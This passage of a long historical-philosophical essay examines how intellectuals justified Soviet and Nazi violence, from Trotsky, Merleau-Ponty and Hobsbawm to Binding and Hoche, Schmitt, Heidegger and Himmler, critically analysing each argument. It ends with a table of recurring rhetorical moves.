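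Kronstadt was harder for him to justify, because attacking rebellious sailors looks very much like setting one group of working people against another. Earlier in 1938 he had argued that the sailors of 1921 were no longer the revolutionaries of 1917 and that many were peasants with little interest in socialism. Even if he was right, his rule protects workers only until the party decides they are no longer proper workers. New International's *Clippings* (1938) mockingly quoted the American socialist Lillian Symes, who called his essay an attempt "to rationalize and defend the Kronstadt massacre".

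The philosopher John Dewey was a friendlier critic. He had chaired the international commission that cleared Trotsky of the Moscow charges in 1937. In *On Their Morals and Ours*, Dewey (1938) agreed with Trotsky that there are no eternal moral truths and that only consequences can justify a means. But he pointed out that "end" can mean either the result people have in mind when they act or the result their action produces, and that only the second can justify what they do. Someone may sincerely aim at freedom but choose a method that produces tyranny, so anyone who takes consequences seriously has to examine what each available method is likely to do before choosing one.

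Trotsky derived his rules of conduct from the class struggle, which he called "this law of all laws". Dewey compared this to a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a biological law and sees no need to investigate further. Even if class struggle did drive history, Dewey argued, it would not follow that it leads to freedom, since a scientific law does not make its outcome good. People can also carry on a class struggle in many ways, from strikes to executions, and a law that covers all of them does not help them choose.

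Trotsky appealed to experience when he rejected assassination, but he never examined one-party rule or hostage-taking in the same way, although by 1938 he had twenty years of evidence. He claimed, without giving a reason, that the Bolsheviks would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives if they had been less generous at the start. Victor Serge, a former Bolshevik who had translated the essay into French, came closer to Dewey's view. The translator of Serge's 1940 *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours* reads it as an admission that the germs of Stalinism were already present in the party's heroic years.

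### Objective guilt and the trial of Bukharin

Stalin's defenders had to explain why so many leaders of the revolution had apparently betrayed it. The most prominent defendant at the last of the three big Moscow trials, in March 1938, was Nikolai Bukharin, a leading party theorist who had opposed the forced collectivisation of farms ten years earlier. The prosecution accused him of espionage, sabotage, complicity in several murders and a plot in 1918 to kill Lenin. Bukharin pleaded guilty to everything his supposed organisation had done, whether or not he had known about it or taken part. He then denied the espionage, the murders and the plot against Lenin, but the court sentenced him to death.

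One way to make sense of such a plea is the doctrine of objective guilt, which holds that a person's guilt depends on the historical effect of an act, not the intention behind it. In Bukharin's case, the argument is that collectivisation paid for the factories that would later arm the Soviet Union against Germany, so if he had stopped it, the country would have been weaker when the Germans attacked. On this view, his opposition helped Germany and made him objectively a traitor, even if he was a loyal communist who had never met a German agent.

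Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born writer who left the Communist Party in 1938, had put this reasoning into his novel *Darkness at Noon* (1940). Its hero, the old revolutionary Rubashov, writes in his prison diary that the government has just shot an agricultural expert and thirty of his colleagues because the expert preferred nitrate fertiliser and the country's leader preferred potash. Rubashov reasons that if potash turns out to be better, history will absolve the leader and the thirty-one deaths will hardly matter. He has sacrificed people himself on the same principle, and in the end, as a last service to the party, he confesses to crimes he did not commit.

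Just before his execution, Rubashov suspects that the mistake was to believe that the end justifies the means. The party had defined an individual as a million people divided by a million, and he now thinks this calculation left something out. A simpler objection to the potash story is that even if the leader was right about fertiliser, the farms could have used potash without anyone being killed.

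Koestler thought loyalty could make a man like Rubashov confess, but it is not clear that loyalty made Bukharin confess. In December 1937 Bukharin wrote to Stalin from prison, swearing he was innocent of the crimes he had admitted to his interrogators. In the same letter he granted that there was something bold in the idea of a general purge and that his own fate mattered little beside it, so he may have half believed in objective guilt. The police also had power over his young wife and baby son, and fear for them is enough to explain much of his plea.

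### Merleau-Ponty's defence of the trials

Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who edited the journal *Les Temps modernes* with Jean-Paul Sartre, answered Koestler in *Humanism and Terror* (1947). He did not claim that the trials had been fair or that the defendants were really spies. He wanted to show that someone who understood all this might still refuse to condemn them. His argument has roughly these steps:

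1. Every regime began in violence and lives by it. Liberal countries fight wars, hold colonies and let people live in poverty, so nobody gets to choose "between purity and violence".
2. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a political act, but doing nothing has effects too.
3. Other people must live with those effects, so a good conscience does not settle whether someone is guilty.
4. What matters about violence is therefore where it leads. A revolutionary may use it if it brings about a humane society that no longer needs it.
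5. Communism at least aims at such a society, and in 1947 it was too early to say that it had failed.

Merleau-Ponty had strong evidence for the first step. In the year his book came out, the French army was putting down a revolt in Madagascar in which, by most estimates, tens of thousands of people died, and few French liberals protested. *Merleau-Ponty's Critique of Marxist Scientism* (O'Neill, 1978) gives a sympathetic account of the argument that Marxists did not invent violence and at least tried to control what bourgeois society accepted as fate. But if colonial massacres are wrong, that is a reason to condemn the Soviet ones too. The fact that all states use violence also doesn't mean they use it equally. The Soviet security police shot 682,000 people in two years, and no Western European democracy did anything like that to its own citizens.

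Merleau-Ponty based his argument for the third step on the German occupation. In 1940 many French people thought that Germany had won and that cooperating was sensible. Some of them meant well. After the liberation, French courts punished collaborators without much regard for their motives, and most of his readers approved. He thought these readers could not then object to Bukharin's conviction just because Bukharin had also meant well.

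A policeman who arrested Jews for the Germans had done something that a court could examine, whereas Bukharin had lost an argument about farming, and the harm in question was what might have happened if he had won. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out in 1970 that Merleau-Ponty had also undermined his own comparison by admitting that collaborators had done more than guess wrongly about the war, and that members of the Resistance were heroes because they took risks when defeat seemed likely. If so, the outcome of the war cannot have made one side guilty and the other innocent, since nobody could then have condemned collaboration before 1945.

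According to the same reviewer, Merleau-Ponty seemed to take three factual claims for granted: that the defendants formed a real opposition, that this opposition would have crippled the country in the coming war, and that the Soviet Union was a workers' state. The second claim was doubtful even in the 1930s. Stalin had many of his best generals shot, and Trotsky observed in *Their Morals and Ours* that this made things easier for Hitler. Walter Krivitsky, a Soviet intelligence defector, argued in 1939 that Stalin was clearing away possible opponents of an alliance with Germany.

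Another problem with the fourth step is that it sets the suffering of prisoners against the happiness of future citizens. Merleau-Ponty justified this by writing that people's lives are so bound up together that there is "a common measure of the evil inflicted upon certain people" and of the good that others get out of it. The reviewer objected that he was asking the victims to look at their own deaths as a historian might centuries later. Merleau-Ponty was right that people depend on one another, but a man who dies in a camp gets nothing from the society that comes after it.

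### Camus, Aron and Merleau-Ponty's retreat

Albert Camus, the novelist and former Resistance editor, quarrelled with Merleau-Ponty over *Humanism and Terror* and replied at length in *The Rebel* (1951). He observed that objective guilt only sounds scientific, because a prosecutor who convicts someone of harming the future relies on results that, he wrote, science could not check until 2000 at the earliest. He also proposed that people may sacrifice others for an end that is absolute and certain to arrive, but may sacrifice only themselves for an end that is neither.

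Camus took his examples from the same circle of Russian terrorists as Lukács. In 1905 one of Savinkov's comrades, Ivan Kaliayev, did not throw his bomb at a grand duke because two children were in the carriage. He killed the grand duke two days later and refused to ask for mercy. Lukács had admired these men for giving up their innocence, whereas Camus admired them for refusing to kill children and for accepting their own deaths, which no official who signed execution lists had to do. Applied strictly, though, Camus's limit would rule out almost any war, including the war against Hitler, which he had supported.

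Public Seminar traces the quarrel that followed. In May 1952 *Les Temps modernes* printed a hostile review of the book, and in August it published Camus's protest with a reply by Sartre that ended their friendship. Sartre wrote that he found the Soviet camps as inadmissible as Camus did, but found the bourgeois press's use of them equally inadmissible. Some newspapers were certainly using the camps for their own purposes, but their motives had no bearing on how many people were in the camps or whether those people should be released.

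The sociologist Raymond Aron attacked the last steps of Merleau-Ponty's argument in *The Opium of the Intellectuals* (1955). Merleau-Ponty hoped for a society in which people recognised one another as equals. Aron asked why anyone should expect this from state ownership and one-party rule, when workers in Britain and Scandinavia had gained so much through unions and elections. He also denied that anyone can judge the present by how history will end, since nobody knows how it will end. Aron agreed with Merleau-Ponty that politics is uncertain, but he took this as a reason to doubt every grand plan and not to kill opponents.

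By then Merleau-Ponty had largely changed his mind. In January 1950 he had written that a country could not be socialist if it kept "one out of every twenty citizens" in a camp. His figure was too high. According to Soviet records, about two and a half million people, or roughly one in seventy, were in camps and labour colonies that year, and about as many again were in places of exile. In the same article he still counted the Soviet Union, on balance, among the forces opposed to exploitation. The Korean War, which began that June, ended his support.

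In *Adventures of the Dialectic* (1955), Merleau-Ponty explained the change. He had written in 1947 that "a different question would arise" if the Soviet Union threatened to impose governments on Europe, and he thought the Korean War had now raised it. His earlier policy of waiting to see how communism turned out had become, he wrote, "a dubious dream". He deserves some credit for saying in advance what would change his mind, which Lukács and Trotsky never did. But his condition concerned Soviet conduct abroad, and he had not said how many deaths inside the country would show that the experiment had failed.

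### Denying the famine

All these writers admitted that the revolution had killed people. Others defended the Soviet Union by denying the facts, which needs a different kind of answer. The clearest case is the denial of the famine of 1932–33.

In March 1933 Gareth Jones, a young Welsh journalist who spoke Russian, left a train in Ukraine and walked through the villages near Kharkiv. Peasants told him that they had no bread and that people were dying. He reported this in Berlin at the end of the month. Two days later Walter Duranty, the Moscow correspondent of the *New York Times* and a recent winner of the Pulitzer Prize, replied in an article headed "Russians Hungry, But Not Starving". Duranty called Jones's judgement hasty and said that a forty-mile walk was a poor sample of so large a country. He wrote that he had inquired at government offices and foreign embassies and found no actual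 starvation, only widespread deaths from "diseases due to malnutrition".

Duranty had a point about the sample. But Jones replied in May that he had visited about twenty villages, and that many foreign diplomats had given him the same account as the peasants. He added that Soviet censorship had turned foreign correspondents into masters of euphemism, who wrote of death from malnutrition instead of starvation. He was right about Duranty, who privately told British diplomats that September that as many as ten million people might have died from lack of food.

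Duranty's article also defended the Soviet leaders on moral grounds. He wrote that "You can't make an omelette without breaking eggs" and compared the leaders to generals who order attacks that will cause heavy casualties, an excuse that would be unnecessary if no one had starved.

The British social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who had helped found the London School of Economics, went to the Soviet Union in 1932. Three years later they published *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?*, which ran to more than a thousand pages and relied heavily on official documents. They dropped the question mark in the second edition, in 1937. They conceded that some districts had gone short of food but denied a general famine, and they excused the government by putting much of the blame for the shortages on peasants who had refused to sow or harvest.

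Koestler saw the famine and still explained it away. He spent a winter of the famine in Kharkiv, when he was still a communist, and later described starving families holding their children up to the windows of his train. His companions told him that these were rich peasants who had resisted collectivisation, and he believed them. He wrote that he had learned to attribute whatever shocked him to the old society and whatever pleased him to the new one.

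Reliable figures can refute a denial. They cannot by themselves refute Merleau-Ponty, who could accept any death toll and ask what it had achieved.

### Hobsbawm's answer

The historian Eric Hobsbawm joined the Communist Party of Great Britain in 1936 and stayed for more than half a century. Michael Ignatieff interviewed him on BBC television in October 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and asked whether knowing that millions of people were dying in the Soviet experiment would have changed his commitment in 1934. Hobsbawm said that no real answer was possible, but "probably not". He argued that mass murder and suffering were universal at the time, and that "the chance of a new world being born in great suffering" would still have been worth backing. He thought the sacrifices had been excessive because the Soviet Union had not turned out to be the beginning of a world revolution.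 When Ignatieff asked whether the loss of fifteen or twenty million people might have been justified if the radiant tomorrow had actually come, Hobsbawm said yes.

He was answering two questions, whether a chance of success justified the deaths and whether actual success would have justified them.

Suppose that only lives matter and that they can be added up, which is generous to Hobsbawm. If twenty million deaths are certain and the chance of a new world is 10 per cent, the new world has to do as much good as saving 200 million lives to make up for them. Even this is too favourable, because socialism might have succeeded without the terror. The deaths can be justified only by how much the terror raises the chance of success. If it raises the chance from 10 per cent to 15, the new world must do as much good as saving 400 million lives. If it lowers the chance, as Trotsky believed Stalin's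 methods did, no benefit could be large enough. Hobsbawm gave no estimate of the chance with or without the terror.

Hobsbawm could have replied that a just society would benefit every later generation, so even a tiny chance of creating one would justify the killing. But if the benefit has no limit, neither does the number of people one may kill for it, and a fascist who promises a thousand years of national glory could make the same argument. The suffering elsewhere in the 1930s would support his case only if the Soviet terror prevented some of it. Hobsbawm did credit the Soviet Union with saving Europe from Hitler, and the Red Army did more than any other army to defeat Germany. But he would have had to show that shooting generals and starving peasants helped to win the war before he could count the victory in the terror's favour.

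The second question removes the uncertainty by assuming that communism succeeded. Even then, the deaths are justified only if success required them, and for many of them this is hard to believe. In the worst year of the famine, the government exported more than a million and a half tonnes of grain, enough to feed about five million people for a year. Keeping that grain at home would have delayed some factories, because the exports paid for machinery, but a delay of a year or two is a much smaller loss than losing the radiant tomorrow that Ignatieff had weighed against the deaths.

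When Hobsbawm talks of backing a chance, he also leaves out whose lives were at risk. In 1934 he was a schoolboy in London. The peasants and prisoners who would die whether or not the experiment succeeded had not agreed to take part.

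## How did German scholars, jurists and doctors justify Nazi violence?

### Binding and Hoche's case for killing patients

The best-known German argument for killing patients appeared in 1920, thirteen years before Hitler came to power, in *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living*. Karl Binding, a retired professor of criminal law, wrote the book with Alfred Hoche, a professor of psychiatry at Freiburg, and died while it was in press. Starting from the principle of consent, they proposed that German law should let people kill some incurable patients.

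Binding wrote the legal half. In the second edition of the German text, *Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens* (1922), his argument runs roughly like this:

1. The law does not forbid suicide, because each person is sovereign over his own life.
2. A doctor who gives a fatal injection to a patient already dying in agony only replaces a painful cause of death with a painless one. This is treatment, not killing.
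3. The law already treats some killings as less serious than others. It punishes killing at the victim's request more mildly than murder, and several older German codes were milder still if the victim was fatally ill.
4. These codes recognised that some lives deserve less protection. A life can lose all value, both to the person living it and to society.
5. The law should therefore permit the killing of such people, as long as it does not break their will to live.

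Binding had three kinds of patient in mind. Some were dying and asked for death. Others had lost consciousness, usually after a terrible injury, and would wake only to misery. The rest had severe mental disabilities. He called them incurable idiots and said they had no will to live or to die.

Binding proposed many safeguards. Nobody could kill a person who wanted to live, however ill or useless, or a mentally disabled person who was happy. The state could not start the process, so a patient, relative, guardian or doctor had to apply, and a mother who cared for her disabled child could object. A panel of two doctors and a lawyer had to agree unanimously. But Binding also wanted to let people kill without the panel's permission when there was no time to ask, and to spare them punishment if the conditions turned out to have been met.

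For patients who ask to die, Binding's argument resembles the modern case for assisted dying, which several countries now accept. That case depends on the patient's own wish. Patients with severe mental disabilities had expressed no such wish, so Binding relied on their not having objected. A newborn baby cannot object either. Binding would presumably have answered that a baby has a future worth protecting, but then his own judgement of a life's value permits the killing, and the patient's missing will to live adds very little to the argument.

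The claim of mercy fails for the same patients. Binding wrote that a permitted killing must at least be a release for the person who dies, yet he conceded that these patients did not find their lives unbearable. Hoche, who wrote the medical half, called them "mentally dead" and said they had no awareness of themselves. He said pity for them was a mistake because they did not suffer. He meant this to answer an objection to killing them, but if they did not suffer, killing them could not be an act of mercy.

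To estimate the cost of care, Hoche wrote to all the relevant German institutions and found that they spent an average of 1,300 marks a year on each patient. He put the number of such patients at 20,000 to 30,000, assumed they lived for about fifty years, and told readers they could easily see what an immense sum the nation was losing. His figures come to between 26 and 39 million marks a year, less than a thousandth of Germany's prewar national income.

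He also compared defeated Germany to a difficult expedition with no room for people of half or quarter strength. He gave two examples from polar exploration, but neither involved killing someone for being weak. One of Captain Scott's companions chose to die, walking out into the snow to improve the others' chances. The American explorer Adolphus Greely had a man shot for stealing food, which had made him stronger than everyone else and therefore dangerous.

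Binding made a similar appeal to sacrifice. He asked readers to picture a battlefield covered with dead young men, and beside it an asylum giving its inmates the greatest care. Justice Holmes soon used the war dead in much the same way to defend sterilisation. Killing patients would not have brought back any soldiers, and the asylums had not given such care. During the war, about 70,000 more of their patients died than in normal times, mainly of hunger and disease.

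Hoche claimed that doctors could select the right patients to kill with complete certainty and that only a layman would worry about mistakes. Binding admitted that a panel might kill someone who would have recovered, but argued that mankind loses so many members through error that one more or less hardly matters.

Hoche also recalled that, as a young assistant, he had been tempted to hasten a dying child's death by a few hours to examine its brain. He resisted, but wrote that hastening the death would have been right if the resulting discovery could later save many lives. During the Second World War the neuropathologist Julius Hallervorden collected hundreds of brains from patients whom other doctors had killed.

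Ewald Meltzer, who ran an institution for disabled children in Saxony, answered Binding and Hoche by arguing that his patients enjoyed their lives. In 1920 he asked their parents whether they would agree to a painless end to their child's life. To his surprise, 119 of the 162 who replied said yes, many of them only under certain conditions. Meltzer still opposed the proposal. Binding had relied on families to protect the patients, so the survey gave Meltzer another reason for his opposition.

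### The killing programme

Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors*, traces Binding and Hoche's argument to Adolf Jost, who argued in 1895 that a state that sacrifices thousands of people in war may also kill to keep the nation healthy. Historians often describe their 1920 book as a step towards Nazi murder. Brody and Cooper, in *Binding and Hoche's "Life Unworthy of Life"*, find that parts of the book foreshadow Nazi thinking but that others contradict what the Nazis did.

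The killing of adults shows that they are right on both points. In October 1939 Hitler signed a note allowing selected doctors to grant incurable patients a "mercy death", and backdated it to the first day of the war. For T-4, the programme of gassing adults, institutions filled in a form on each patient's diagnosis, length of stay and ability to work. Three medical referees marked each form, usually without seeing the patient. One referee, Hermann Pfannmüller, marked about 2,000 forms in less than three weeks. Nobody asked the patients or their families for consent, and the families received letters giving an invented cause of death.

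Officials had dropped almost all of Binding's safeguards, but they kept Hoche's argument about the cost of care. A T-4 statistician calculated that killing 70,273 people would save more than 880 million marks over ten years. Hoche reportedly condemned the programme after he received the ashes of a relative.

Binding told doctors and lawyers that some patients' lives had negative value, which left only his procedure to protect those patients. A government at war could easily discard that procedure, so it is a weak defence of Binding to say that the later programme broke his rules.

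### Von Galen's sermon

Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings from the pulpit on 3 August 1941. He had already reported them to the public prosecutor, because no law permitted them and the criminal code required anyone who knew of a planned murder to report it. He told his congregation that officials were treating patients like old machines or lame horses, which owners destroy when they are no longer useful.

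Von Galen then applied the officials' principle to other people. If it is right to kill people because they are unproductive, he argued, it is also right to kill workers who have ruined their health in their jobs, soldiers who come home crippled, and everyone who grows old and frail. Only another secret order would be needed to extend the programme to them, he warned, and nobody could trust a doctor again. He also cited the commandment against killing, but listeners did not need to share his faith to follow the argument about soldiers. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union six weeks earlier, and many listeners had sons or husbands at the front.

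Binding could have replied that wounded soldiers want to live and that his proposal would have protected them. That reply answers von Galen only if the patient's will is what matters. It does not defend Hoche's argument from cost or the questions about work on the T-4 forms. The killing had already spread beyond asylums, since T-4 doctors had begun selecting sick prisoners in concentration camps that spring. The patients killed in the gas chambers included veterans of the First World War.

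People copied the sermon and passed it on, and British aircraft dropped it as a leaflet. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang von Galen, but Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that the regime would then lose the support of von Galen's region for the rest of the war. But in 1943 the authorities beheaded four clergymen from Lübeck whose offences included distributing von Galen's sermons.

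Hitler stopped the gassing of asylum patients on 24 August. Historians disagree about how much the sermon contributed. Unrest had been growing for months, and other churchmen had protested in private. The programme had also killed roughly as many people as its planners wanted. Many of its staff later ran the death camps of Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka in occupied Poland.

After Hitler halted the gassings, doctors and nurses in ordinary hospitals went on killing adults by starvation and overdoses. The killing of disabled children never stopped. The Holocaust museum in Washington estimates that about 200,000 people died in all the euthanasia programmes. If that is right, the gassings account for little more than a third of the deaths. Von Galen made no such public protest when the regime deported Germany's Jews.

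### Schmitt and the leader as judge

Lothar Kreyssig was the only German judge who openly tried to stop the killing of patients. In 1940 the minister of justice, Franz Gürtner, showed him Hitler's note authorizing the killings and told him that he could not remain a judge unless he accepted the Führer's will as a source of law. Carl Schmitt, a professor of law in Berlin, had argued for this doctrine in 1934, when he defended the murder of Hitler's opponents.

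Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, Hitler had the leaders of the SA, his own party's street fighters, killed along with several conservatives and old enemies. The dead included SA leader Ernst Röhm, former chancellor Kurt von Schleicher and Schleicher's wife. The killers mistook some victims for people with similar names. Vagts (2012), in *Carl Schmitt's Ultimate Emergency*, notes that Hitler put the number of dead at 77, that the real number was two or three times as high, and that nobody ever produced evidence of a plot to seize power.

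On 3 July the government passed a law declaring the killings legal as self-defence of the state. Officials who break the law in an emergency are commonly forgiven afterwards in this way. Schmitt thought the government had conceded too much. In "The Führer Protects Justice", published on 1 August in a law journal he edited, he argued that Hitler had not needed forgiveness.

Schmitt started with a naval mutiny in 1917. The government had accused socialist politicians of dealing with the mutineers, but the Reichstag objected that there was no conclusive proof of treason. A year later the German state collapsed. Schmitt concluded that a state which insists on legal procedure protects its enemies, and that its constitution becomes "the Magna Carta of traitors". He then argued that all law comes from a people's right to life, so the leader responsible for the people's survival must also be its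 highest judge. On this view, when the leader acts in a moment of danger, he creates law rather than breaking or suspending it. Schmitt called the killings "true judging". He held that the law of 3 July only recorded which days and actions Hitler's decision had covered.

Schmitt had not gone this far before. In 1922 he had defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he reasoned that legal rules work only in normal conditions, so someone must be able to suspend them when order breaks down. That theory still distinguishes between applying the law and suspending it, a distinction that disappears if the leader's act is itself law.

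His history was also wrong. Germany lost the war because its army failed to defeat the Allies, and the army's own commanders asked the government to make peace. Even if he had been right about 1917, the killings would not have been judgements, because a judge hears the accused and may acquit him, and nobody gave Röhm or Schleicher a hearing.

Schmitt admitted that some of the killings during those three days, those Hitler had not authorised, might have been unjust, and he wanted them severely punished. But he said courts could not decide which killings these were. By this reasoning, the killing of an innocent man whom a squad had mistaken for someone else was either justice of the highest kind or a serious crime, depending on whether Hitler approved or disowned it.

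The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had already given a good answer in 1931, when Schmitt wanted Germany's president, not a court, to guard the constitution. Kelsen replied that a constitution exists to limit the people in power, and that nobody should judge his own case.

Vagts points out that the murders were over by August and that Schmitt, although he had known Schleicher, had no reason to fear for his life. Some scholars explain his support for Hitler by ambition. Others think his hostility to liberalism and to Jews had prepared him for it. He probably had both motives, and the article does little to separate them. The article did not secure his position for long. Rivals accused him of becoming a Nazi only for his career, and in 1936 he lost his influence in the legal profession. By then the doctrine no longer depended on him, since Hans Frank, a leading Nazi lawyer, had also called Hitler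 Germany's "supreme judge" in a September 1934 speech at the Nuremberg rally, *The Impact of National Socialist Thinking on the German Legal System*.

### Heidegger as rector

Martin Heidegger, one of the best-known philosophers in Germany, told his students not to rely on arguments, whereas Binding and Schmitt had offered arguments that readers could check. He became rector of the University of Freiburg in April 1933 and joined the Nazi Party on 1 May. In his inaugural address he rejected academic freedom as merely negative and committed the university to the mission of the German people. That November, in his *Address to German Students* (1933), he wrote, "Let not propositions and 'ideas' be the rules of your Being," and told them that "The Führer alone is the present and future German reality and its law."

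Schmitt wrote something similar nine months later, but Heidegger gave no premises that a student who disagreed could refute. Earlier in the address, Heidegger had told students not to live by propositions.

Heidegger also acted on these views. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The King Is Dead*, he helped to enforce anti-Jewish laws against staff and students and campaigned for Hitler in the November 1933 plebiscite. The historian Hugo Ott found that Heidegger had reported the chemist Hermann Staudinger to the authorities for his pacifism during the First World War and recommended dismissing him without a pension. One of Heidegger's defenders disputes this reading of the documents. Staudinger kept his post.

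Heidegger stopped students from putting up an antisemitic poster at the university entrance and seems to have forbidden a book-burning there. He often quarrelled with Nazi officials, some of whom thought his writing gibberish. According to *Introduction to Martin Heidegger's "The German Student as Worker"*, in Logos, he wanted to be the movement's philosophical leader, or, as the scholar Otto Pöggeler put it, "to lead the leader". Heidegger resigned as rector in April 1934 but stayed in the party until 1945.

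Scholars still argue about whether Heidegger's support for the Nazis came from his philosophy. His defenders see it as a brief mistake by an unworldly man. Karl Löwith, a former student who had left Germany because of his Jewish descent, recalled suggesting to Heidegger in Rome in 1936 that his politics followed from his philosophy. By Löwith's account, Heidegger agreed and cited his concept of historicity, which describes how people exist in history. Heidegger's private notebooks from the 1930s and 1940s, published from 2014, contain antisemitic remarks that connect Jews with his broader account of the decline of the West. After reading them, Günter Figal resigned as president of the Martin Heidegger Society, though he still considered the earlier work separate from the notebooks.

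Figal's distinction seems reasonable. *Being and Time*, Heidegger's main work of 1927, contains no theory of race. Hannah Arendt, Hans Jonas and Löwith learned a great deal from him without becoming Nazis, so the book does not lead to Hitler by itself. But it praises resoluteness without saying what people should resolve to do, which his students joked about. Heidegger could therefore choose Hitler resolutely without contradicting anything he had written.

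### How many educated Germans took part?

The historian Michael Kater estimated from a sample of records that about 45 per cent of German physicians joined the Nazi Party at some time, a much higher share than in the population as a whole. Around 7 per cent joined the SS, the organisation that ran the concentration camps. Membership doesn't prove that a doctor believed in Nazi ideas, because it also helped careers, especially once the regime had driven out Jewish doctors, freeing their posts. Nor does it show which doctors were involved in the killing of patients. The Viennese paediatrician Hans Asperger never joined the party but referred disabled children to a clinic where staff murdered patients.

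The professors' declaration of allegiance to Hitler is weaker evidence. German academics presented it at a ceremony in Leipzig on 11 November 1933, with nearly 900 names. Most German academics did not sign it. The participating institutions included Göttingen, Hamburg and Marburg but not the universities of Berlin or Munich, so some of those who did not sign may simply not have been asked. The regime had also begun dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics that April, and those who remained knew they might lose their posts if they refused. The mathematician Emil Artin signed, and he lost his post in 1937 because his wife was of Jewish descent.

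Many of the men who organised mass murder were highly educated. Michael Wildt studied 221 leading officials of the Reich Security Main Office, which directed the secret police and the Einsatzgruppen, the units that shot Jews behind the front in the Soviet Union. About two-thirds of the officials had been to university and about a third had doctorates. In Einsatzgruppe A, which killed mainly in the Baltic states, nine of the seventeen leaders had doctorates. Many of these doctorates were in law, where a thesis could be short, and the security police preferred to recruit lawyers as officers. Most of the men who did the shooting had no degree, so these figures can't show that education made people more likely to kill, but they do show that it didn't reliably stop them.

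### Himmler's morality for one people

Many of these men, educated or not, did not think they had given up morality. The historian Claudia Koonz and others have found that perpetrators often kept a demanding moral code but applied it only to their own people. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, set out this code in a speech to SS generals at Posen, in occupied Poland, on 4 October 1943.

In a 1943 speech, Heinrich Himmler told SS generals that an SS man must be honest, decent, loyal and comradely to people of his own blood and to nobody else. He said that if ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch was finished. He also spoke openly about the extermination of the Jews. He said that most of his listeners knew what it was like to see a thousand corpses lying together, and that enduring this and having "remained decent" had made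 them hard. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett later used the speech as an example of a bad morality overriding sympathy.

Himmler argued that the Jews wanted to destroy the German people, and that the Germans therefore had a moral right and a duty to kill them first. But he said that SS men had no right to enrich themselves with a single fur, watch or cigarette from the dead, and that he had ordered the death penalty for anyone who did.

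The claim of self-defence was false. The Jews of Europe had no state or army and posed no such threat to Germany, and many of the dead were small children. Two days later, Himmler told party leaders that he had not felt entitled to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge, using the murder of the men to justify murdering the children. He also gave no argument for limiting decency to people of the same blood, and the regime did not extend it even to all Germans, who made up most of the patients killed under T-4.

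An SS court had applied the same code a few months earlier, in May 1943, when it sentenced an officer named Max Täubner to ten years in prison after he had murdered hundreds of Jews without orders. The judges punished him for cruelty, for letting his men run wild and for taking photographs. They said they were not punishing him for the killings as such, because in their view the Jews had to be exterminated. Himmler pardoned him in January 1945.

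Himmler had reasons to flatter his generals and to remind them that they were accomplices, so his speech does not prove that they all felt decent. Many SS men stole whatever they could. But Täubner's judges were explaining his sentence to other SS members and had no need to impress outsiders, so their reasoning is better evidence that some perpetrators took the code seriously.

### Fisher's letter for Verschuer

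After the war, some scientists defended German colleagues by pointing to their good intentions. Otmar von Verschuer had directed a leading institute for anthropology and human heredity in Berlin. The institute received blood samples and the eyes of murdered prisoners from Auschwitz, where his former assistant Josef Mengele was a camp doctor. In 1948 Ronald Fisher, whose calculations had supported the British campaign for sterilisation, wrote a reference for Verschuer.

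Aylward and colleagues report that Fisher vouched for the "unquestioned value" of Verschuer's pre-war research. Fisher was also sure that the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock", especially through "the elimination of manifest defectives", and said that in Verschuer's place he would have supported them too. His opinion was influential because he was professor of genetics at Cambridge and had recently been president of the Genetical Society.

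Fisher may have used "elimination" to mean only sterilisation, since eugenicists often used the word for preventing births. But an American court at Nuremberg had sentenced Hitler's doctor Karl Brandt to death in August 1947, partly for his role in killing patients, and by 1948 it was hard to write about the Nazis and "defectives" without recalling this. Fisher may also have been right that some Nazis were sincere. Binding was probably sincere too, but his proposal was still dangerous to patients. In 1951 Verschuer became professor of human genetics at Münster, where von Galen had preached against the killing of patients in 1941.

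## What do these arguments have in common, and could a reader have spotted the error?

Aristotle, Calhoun, Binding and Merleau-Ponty would have agreed about very little, but six kinds of argument recur in their writing and that of their allies. Each depends on a premise that the author usually leaves unstated, and a reader who writes that premise out can see what the author still has to prove.

| Move | Example | Hidden premise |
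|---|---|---|
| A factual claim the audience could not check | Calhoun told the Senate that black Africans had never been as civilised as they were under American slavery | A speaker with an interest in the answer has got it right |
| Harm called a benefit to its victim | Binding described killing disabled patients as a release for them | Other people know better than the victim what is good for the victim |
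| A true criticism of the rival system | Fitzhugh described the misery of British mines and factories | There are only two systems to choose from |
| Certain harm now for an uncertain benefit later | Hobsbawm thought the chance of a new world worth backing despite millions of deaths | The benefit will come, and will not come without the harm |
| Technical difficulty that discourages objection | Mallet asked Fisher for something hard to understand | People who cannot follow a calculation have no business doubting its assumptions |
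| Victims' testimony disqualified in advance | Sepúlveda compared Indians who hated their conquerors to delirious patients | The victims' objections are only a sign of what is wrong with them |

Calhoun introduced his claim about Africa with "I appeal to facts", but he offered no figures or witnesses, and hardly any of the senators had been there.

Some writers used several moves at once. In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, Cartwright described not only an illness that supposedly made slaves run away but also one he named dysaesthesia aethiopica, which overseers called rascality. Slaves who had it broke tools, cut up the crops they were hoeing and quarrelled with their overseers. Cartwright conceded that the damage looked intentional but blamed it on dulled nerves, treating possible protest as a symptom. He wrote that slaves who raised their heads to their master's level should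 be punished for "their own good". The Greek name made his claims look like medicine, and according to the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005), the paper first appeared in a reputable medical journal.

### Would the same signs condemn abolition?

These moves are useful warning signs only if they are rarer in good arguments than in bad ones, and a reader can't learn that from a collection of discredited arguments. Abolition is a good comparison because it also sounded extreme. William Lloyd Garrison, who edited the best-known American abolitionist newspaper, demanded immediate emancipation in 1831 and burned a copy of the Constitution in public in 1854. In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that people at the time can find it hard to tell a movement like abolition from one like Prohibition, which later generations thought misguided.

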